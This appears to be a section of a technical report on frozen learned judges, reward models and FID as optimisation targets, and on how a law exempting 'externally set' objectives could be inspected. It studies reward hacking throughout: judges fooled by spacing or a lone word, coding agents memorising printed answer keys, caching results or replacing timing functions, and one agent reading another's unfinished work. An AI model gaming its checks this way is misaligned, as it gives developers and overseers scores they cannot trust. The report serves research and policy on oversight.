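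### Checking winners against human labels

People can provide that evidence by grading some of the search's winners on questions the search never used. The customer-service company could ask experienced staff to check 200 answers written under the winning instruction. If the staff pass 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a large drop in quality, but not to confirm a two-point improvement.

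A learned judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates can replace at most half of the human labels an evaluation needs, no matter how a developer corrects its verdicts. Kohli cites a 2025 proof of this limit by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt.

Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small trusted set of labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. In one test on eight datasets of factual claims, they used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose among four ways of combining the judges' votes. The procedure chose a simple majority every time, so it served as a safeguard but did not improve on majority voting.

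Using a holdout to choose between candidates also makes it less reliable for measuring them. Suppose people grade 20 equally good finalists on 200 questions each, and the true pass rate is 80%. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring finalist will appear about 5 points better than it is. Choosing a winner this way makes the human grades part of the objective, so the developer needs new questions to measure the winner. Human labels can also be wrong from the start, or become wrong when they are put into the test, as happened with the tax clauses.

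### Hand-coded gates that outrank the judge

A gate is a rule, written as ordinary code, that rejects a candidate whatever score the judge gives it. It works best when it checks something the developer requires. The customer-service company could compare every deadline and amount in an answer with its refund table and reject the answer if any of them is wrong. The judge might still overrate a confident tone, but the gate would reject a confident answer that gave a false deadline. A rule of this kind can't check whether the explanation is clear.

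Rules that ban known exploits offer less protection. In four runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers used a rule to block one of the 14 tricks, imitating a developer who patches a weakness. In each run, the model exploited another trick instead. These models had seen all 14 tricks in earlier training, which probably made switching easier than it would be for an ordinary model. MADE's yes-or-no requirements would be weaker than a gate, because a learned judge decides whether each one is met.

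Hand-coded checks can reject good work as well. One of Wahi's rules required an agent's quotation to share at least half of its words with the reviewer's, and it failed agents that correctly quoted only the important sentence. In another case, an agent returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring script was written for a different structure and crashed, so the prompt risked a score of zero. A search that has to satisfy such rules will learn their author's formatting habits.

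### Retraining the judge on what the search finds

None of these checks corrects the judge. A developer can correct it by collecting the answers that exploited it, having people label them, and training a new version on them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues almost eliminated a judge's vulnerability to a known trick by adding negative examples to its training data. Retraining also relaxes the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, because each round adds comparisons, which cover the kind of answer the search now produces.

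In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this process for four rounds. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. They trained a small reward model on these choices and optimised the language model against it. They then started the next round with the new model's answers.

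Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far instead of only the latest ones. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and every design still had a little overoptimisation after four. Language models that overoptimised in an early round often failed to recover when the next round continued training them. Restarting from the original model was more reliable, but it limited how far optimisation could go.

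The gold model stood in for people, so the experiment shows a small judge moving closer to a larger frozen one. Any mistake in the gold model would have passed into every new version of the small judge. The risk is greater when the labels come from the system under training. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a model that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts. They cite work in which a model's own reward signals often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that human preference data is still necessary.

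In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train two other models. The Hacker learns to find the reward model's weaknesses, and the Auditor learns to recognise the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal state. An Auditor trained on one type of task also helped to suppress exploits on others. The reward model's weights never change, but if the Auditor's verdict affects the reward, the objective changes whenever the Auditor learns.

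### Who approves the next version

A check can therefore leave the judge's weights alone and still change the target:

| Check | Judge's weights | Objective while the search runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule or KL penalty set in advance | Frozen | Fixed |
| Panel of frozen judges chosen in advance | Frozen | Fixed |
| Human grades for the final winner only | Frozen | Fixed |
| Gate written before the search | Frozen | Fixed |
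| Gate added after an exploit appears | Frozen | Changes |
| Separate auditor that keeps learning and affects the score | Frozen | Changes |
| Judge retrained on the search's outputs | Change | Changes |

In the last three rows, the objective changes in response to what the search has found. That is the purpose of the repair, since a judge can't learn to reject an exploit it has never seen. But the search then influences its own objective, even when people write every label, because it determines which answers they see.

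With human approval, the customer-service company would run its search against version 1 of the judge and then stop. Staff would grade the winning answers, and engineers would train version 2 on those grades. They would test it on human-graded answers that neither version had been trained on, and someone would decide whether to adopt it. The search would then restart and rescore its surviving instructions, because retraining can shift a reward model's scale so that a 7 from one version is not comparable to a 7 from the other.

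Automatic updating, as in PromptOps, skips the pause and the human decision, so exploits have less time to spread and nobody has to be available to approve a change. But a faulty update takes effect immediately, and the search begins to build on it.

The empty rubric is a small example of what can go wrong when a loop updates a judge automatically. The update was an improvement by the loop's own measure, but anyone who read the new prompt would have seen immediately that the rubric was gone. A human audit eventually found the problem.

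Updates to a reward model's weights are harder to approve because nobody can read weights the way they read a prompt. The reviewer has to rely on test results, which can mislead. Someone who saw only that Wahi's tuned judge matched 80% of the ratings on 15 directories would probably have approved it, though it matched barely half across the full set.

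## In what sense a frozen learned judge is externally set

The argument for exempting ordinary AutoML from a ban on AIs improving AIs assumes that people set the objective. Whether that holds for a frozen learned judge depends on what "set" means, because "externally set" can refer to at least five properties:

- **Fixed:** the objective stays the same while the search runs.
- **Human-chosen:** people outside the search picked it.
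- **Readable:** a person can read it in advance and tell what it rewards.
- **Independent:** it shares neither weights nor mistakes with the system being searched over or the system doing the searching.
- **Checkable:** a person can confirm its verdicts without asking another model.

None of the proposals to restrict AI research separates these properties. The division into five, the ratings in the next table and the later classification of searches are the author's own analysis.

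Weston and Foerster's classification has a single column for the objective, which is either fixed or learnable. They list reinforcement learning with fixed or verifiable rewards under fixed objectives, and RLAIF, in which a language model supplies the preference labels, under learnable ones. A reward model trained on another model's labels and then frozen fits both descriptions, since it was learned but stays fixed during the search.

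### Six objectives compared

| Objective | Fixed | Human-chosen | Readable | Independent | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on human labels | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| FID, an image metric | If the network and image processing stay the same | Yes | The formula only | Usually | Partly |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | The model, but not its verdicts | No | Depends on its training | On a sample |
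| Prompted model hosted by a vendor | Only if the vendor keeps the version | The model and prompt, but not the verdicts | The prompt only | Depends on its training | On a sample |
| Model that grades itself | No | The starting model and prompt | The prompt only | No | On a sample |

Anyone who has a candidate's predicted probabilities can recompute its validation loss. A person can also read every label in a human-labelled test, though not always the reason behind it. "On a sample" means people can grade some of the outputs, provided they know enough about the subject. The customer-service company could have staff check 200 answers, but not the 20,000 its search produces in a night.

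### FID: a formula on top of a trained network

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, has been the standard automatic score for image generators for nearly a decade. Researchers usually treat it as an ordinary metric, although a neural network does much of the work. As Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, it compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones:

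1. Inception-V3, a network trained to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into categories, turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features.
2. A program computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features, once for the real images (*r*) and once for the generated ones (*g*).
3. The program then computes the distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances:

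FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have 12 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

This formula is simple, but it doesn't show what the 2,048 features respond to, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had to find out by experiment. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, and the parts of generated portraits that affected FID most were mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. The researchers then selected generated portraits so that Inception's top categories occurred as often as in real photographs. FID fell by 11.3%, but the same distance computed with CLIP, a network trained to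 match images with captions, fell by only 0.7%, so the selection had hardly improved the pictures.

FID is also not always independent of the generator it scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe an image generator, FastGAN, that was trained using a network already trained to classify ImageNet images. Its FID was comparable to that of a stronger generator, StyleGAN2, but people rated its images as worse.

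Direct optimisation produces larger errors. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their features in a frozen Inception network had the right mean and covariance. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs held back for testing. Both numbers are high because FID rises when the sets are small.

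Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained image generators directly on FID and reached 0.72, below the 1.68 that real validation images score. The training made the images look better, but generators trained on the features of newer networks produced even better-looking images with a worse FID. *AdvFD* (2026) calls it "Fréchet hacking" when a generator's score improves much more slowly when measured with other networks than with the frozen one it trains against.

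FID therefore has one of the main weaknesses of a frozen reward model, even though hardly anyone calls it a judge. One advantage it keeps is that people supply the real images that define its target, whereas in a reward model the standard of what is good also comes from the network.

### A model that grades itself

In self-rewarding training, the judge is the model under training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed it because they considered a frozen reward model a bottleneck, since it can't improve while the language model does. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which gave a model they call M1. The loop then ran as follows:

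1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and a program averages the grades.
4. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to each prompt form a pair, and direct preference optimization on these pairs turns M1 into M2.
5. M2 writes and grades a new set of answers in the same way, which produces M3.

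The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. GPT-4 judged these comparisons without a length correction, so longer answers may account for part of the rise. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's grading also came to agree more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics.

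People still contributed a good deal to this objective. They wrote the grading prompt, which awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model wrote the grading examples used to train M1, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

Whether the objective was fixed depends on what counts as one search. M1 did not change while it graded the answers used to train M2, so each round had a frozen judge, but over the whole procedure the judge changed whenever the model did. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current model, so an answer scores well if the model was already likely to write it. That version has no grading criteria for a person to read.

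In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a model's grades for its own answers can diverge from their correctness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K school mathematics problems in a format that left it little room to reason, judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

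Freezing the judge would not have exposed this. Zhou also had a frozen copy of the starting model grade wrong answers, and it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solution, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's score and the true accuracy barely changed. That gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. It was only 9 points after training when the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy.

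Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Both had accepted many wrong answers from the start, so the training caused only part of the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites 2025 work that found that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes.

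Changing the procedure helped much more than changing the judge. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2%. A judge with the same weights can therefore give a fairly independent verdict, at least where a problem has one answer that a program can compare. I doubt this would work for judging the tone of a customer-service reply, because there is no single right answer for the judge to commit to.

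### Choosing a judge without choosing its verdicts

People arguably set a learned judge only in a weaker sense. A developer chooses a judge after seeing how it grades some examples, and the search then produces candidates unlike those examples. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the judge accepted the word "Solution" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. That verdict followed from the judge's fixed weights, but nobody had decided that the word should count as correct.

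Developers often have no evidence that a judge's verdicts are valid on the outputs that matter most. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to write moral arguments, using the model itself as judge. The researchers validated their judges on arguments written by people but, as they acknowledge, not on those written by the trained model. They therefore based their central conclusion on three measures that need no judge.

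The standard may also have passed through several models before it reached the developer. The judges in the Meta and Yale experiment learned to grade from gpt-oss-120b, and many public reward models learned from labels supplied by a language model. A company that adopts such a judge chooses it freely, but the judge's preferences are generalised from another model's generalisations. Unless the company traces the training data, it may not know which human decisions the judge started from, or whether any of them concerned refunds.

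Training can also turn a judge's slight bias into an unintended rule. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes trained models that refuse to give correct answers they are able to produce, because the judge gave answers of that kind lower scores.

Finally, freezing the weights leaves the rest of the objective open to change. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) kept a judge's weights fixed and showed that natural-looking changes to its rubric could pass a benchmark check while lowering the judge's accuracy on other material by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. A vendor that hosts the judge can also replace the model without changing its name. The customer-service company could detect this by regrading the same stored answers every day, but it could not prevent the change and might be unable to get the old version back.

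### Fixed functions, gamed formulas and unwritten standards

A defender of the exemption can reply that a frozen network is as fixed a function as any formula. Given the same input and settings, it returns the same score, and anyone with the weights could in principle calculate that score by hand. Being unable to predict a verdict can't be the problem either, because an engineer who picks validation loss also has to run the search to find out which of 100 networks will win.

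This reply is right that a frozen judge is fixed, and it refutes any argument that assumes the judge changes. But the engineer who uses validation loss already knows the standard and is ignorant only of the candidates. Whichever network wins, she can say that it won because it gave more probability to the validation text. An engineer using the leading Skywork reward model would also have been ignorant of part of the standard, because she would not have known that triple spaces between words raised the score of a political answer.

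Searches also game hand-coded metrics. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) documented a clear case with a loop modelled on Karpathy's. The agents had to write a program that takes a noisy transcript of a Quran recitation, identifies the verses, and splits the transcript by verse. A script that the agents could read but not change scored the program on 258 recordings by adding up three kinds of error. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

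Lower scores are better, and a program that always declines to answer scores 2.0. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. Much of Codex's lead came from memorised answers. Its three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program mapped a particular garbled transcript to its verse. Claude's programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers. The script had made memorisation easy by printing the expected answer whenever a program got one wrong, and there was no separate test set.

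Askarbekuly and colleagues then held back 107 recordings, told both agents about them, stopped printing the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised verse numbers disappeared, but because all four changes were made at once, we can't tell which mattered most. On the new recordings, Codex's programs were slightly better than Claude's at identifying and splitting verses (0.085 against 0.121), so its earlier programs probably contained a good method as well as the memorised answers.

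The example shows that an objective can be fixed, human-chosen, readable and independent and still reward the wrong thing. It also shows why readability is useful. Every verse number has six digits, so the researchers could find out what had happened by counting the memorised ones in the finished programs with a short script, without needing a model. They could then close the loophole by changing a few lines of the setup.

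Other hand-coded metrics are harder to protect from cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores programs for graphics processors by their running time. Some agents computed a result during the correctness check, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Others replaced the timing function itself. The benchmark's designers added many coded defences, and they also use a language-model judge to look for disguised tricks in submitted code. A formula still scores the running time, but a learned judge now helps decide whether that score counts.

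*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested that kind of judge on 453 fast programs that had already passed its hidden tests. A GPT judge and a Claude judge both flagged the same six programs, four of which were real cheating. The GPT judge alone flagged another 34, and the Claude judge alone flagged another eight. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that even defining cheating takes judgement, because skilled programmers also tune software to the workload they expect. Its suggested test is whether the speedup would remain if someone replaced the benchmark's data with equivalent data.

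Labelled data contains unstated judgement too. Somebody had to decide that the Quran dataset would leave out the opening formulas that reciters say before a passage, except in the first chapter, where one of them counts as a verse. Two recordings were labelled inconsistently, so the official answers scored 0.008 instead of zero when Askarbekuly and colleagues evaluated them, and two of the Codex programs did better. Both agents reported one label as a probable mistake. The researchers checked it and agreed, and correcting it brought the score of the official answers to exactly zero.

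Anyone who accepts accuracy on 100,000 human comparisons as externally set, but not a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, needs to explain the difference. The best explanation is that the labels apply only to the cases people looked at. A person made each decision, and another person can revisit it. The reward model extends those decisions to every possible text, and no person has made or reviewed most of the resulting verdicts. The difference is real, but it shrinks when the search stays close to the labelled cases.

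### A difference of degree

I think these objections leave a difference of degree. Objectives vary in how much of the score follows from decisions that people made and can inspect. Validation loss is near the high end and a self-grading model near the low end, with human labels, FID and frozen reward models in between. I see no natural line between FID and a reward model, since both rely on frozen networks that people chose for good reasons and that respond to features nobody listed.

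The amount of search matters as much as the type of objective. A reward model used to pick the best of 16 answers, with people checking the winners, probably gives its developers roughly what they wanted. An agent that spends a month minimizing the value of a simple formula, with access to the answer key, may not. Ranking these two cases by their objectives alone would put them in the wrong order.

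The sharpest distinction is whether an objective changes in response to what the search finds. A self-grading model and a judge retrained on the search's winners do, while a frozen reward model and FID don't. But this distinction is only as clear as the definition of a single search, because any changing objective can be described as a series of fixed ones.

### Applying this to an exemption

Suppose a law banned AIs from improving AIs but exempted automated search with an externally set objective. On a lenient reading, it would be enough for the objective to stay fixed. On a demanding reading, the objective would also have to be readable and independent. Four searches show where the readings differ:

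| Search | Lenient reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| TPE tunes a model's training settings to lower validation loss | Exempt | Exempt |
| Claude rewrites a model's training code to lower validation loss | Exempt | Exempt |
| An evolutionary search picks training data for a chatbot, and a frozen reward model scores the chatbot's answers | Exempt | Not exempt, because nobody can read the judge |
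| A model trains on its own grades for several rounds | Not exempt, unless each round counts as a separate search | Not exempt |

The readings disagree clearly only about the reward-model search. The lenient reading would allow a developer to train a judge of promising research ideas, freeze it, and let it direct a month-long search for better training methods. People would have chosen that judge, but they might well be unable to say what it was selecting for. The demanding reading would prevent this, but it would also exclude a great deal of ordinary work, including any search that tunes an image generator by FID. If the law counted a new instruction as an improvement to an AI, it would also exclude the customer-service company's search for a better instruction.

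The lenient reading has a loophole. A developer could freeze the judge for a week, replace it with the model the search had just produced, and start again, and each week's run would qualify. To close the loophole, the law would have to treat runs as one search whenever the results of an earlier run shape the objective of a later one. Self-rewarding training would then fail the lenient reading without any exception.

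A more serious problem is that both readings exempt the search in which Claude rewrites training code. The objective passes every test in the first table, but an AI system is doing the research. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement would want to restrict this kind of search if it ran on frontier models. Besides requiring that people set the objective, an exemption would therefore need rules about what proposes the candidates and how capable the resulting models may be.

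### What an inspector could verify

A middle reading could exempt a search with an unreadable judge if the search met conditions an inspector can verify. Four such conditions seem practical, though each leaves some question unresolved.

Before the search starts, the developer would record a cryptographic hash of the judge's weights, prompt, decoding settings and parser. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes. Askarbekuly and colleagues froze their data and scoring script this way. An inspector could later recompute the hashes and rerun some of the scores. With a hosted judge, the vendor would have to certify the version, because the developer never has the weights. Pinning the judge this way proves that the objective stayed the same, but it doesn't measure the objective's quality.

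An inspector could check that the judge is separate from the model under training by confirming from the files that their weights differ, and from training records that neither learned from the other's outputs. This would rule out plain self-grading, but Zhou's results with Llama and Gemma show that it would not establish that the two make different mistakes. To establish that, the inspector would have to test both on answers of known quality, including some that a search had optimised.

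The law could limit search by capping the number of candidates, the computing power or the running time. In the Quran experiment, every change left an entry in the version history, so an outsider can count the attempts. The cap would have to cover restarts and parallel runs against the same judge, or a developer could stay within it by splitting one long search into many short ones. Choosing the number would be difficult because the known limits on useful search come from judges trained on a countable set of comparisons. A regulator would probably have to settle on a round figure and adjust it.

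If people have graded a sample of the winning answers, an inspector could check who made the labels and when, regrade some of the answers, and test whether the search could have reached the questions or the labels. The last test needs care. In the Quran experiment, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". Nobody had told the agents not to do these things. The researchers discarded the affected run and gave each later one a fresh copy of the files with no test data on the disk.

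Even a few reliable labels can help if developers build them into the objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy eventually collapsed while its reward from a learned evaluator kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse. After its model learned to insert praise for its own output, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) based part of the reward on a coded correctness check, which ignores such praise.

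Of the four conditions, only human checks directly test whether the judge's verdicts are right. They are also the hardest to extend to more difficult tasks. Staff at the customer-service company can recognise a wrong refund date, but a panel grading new training methods for a frontier model may have to wait for experimental results or rely on another model to explain the methods.
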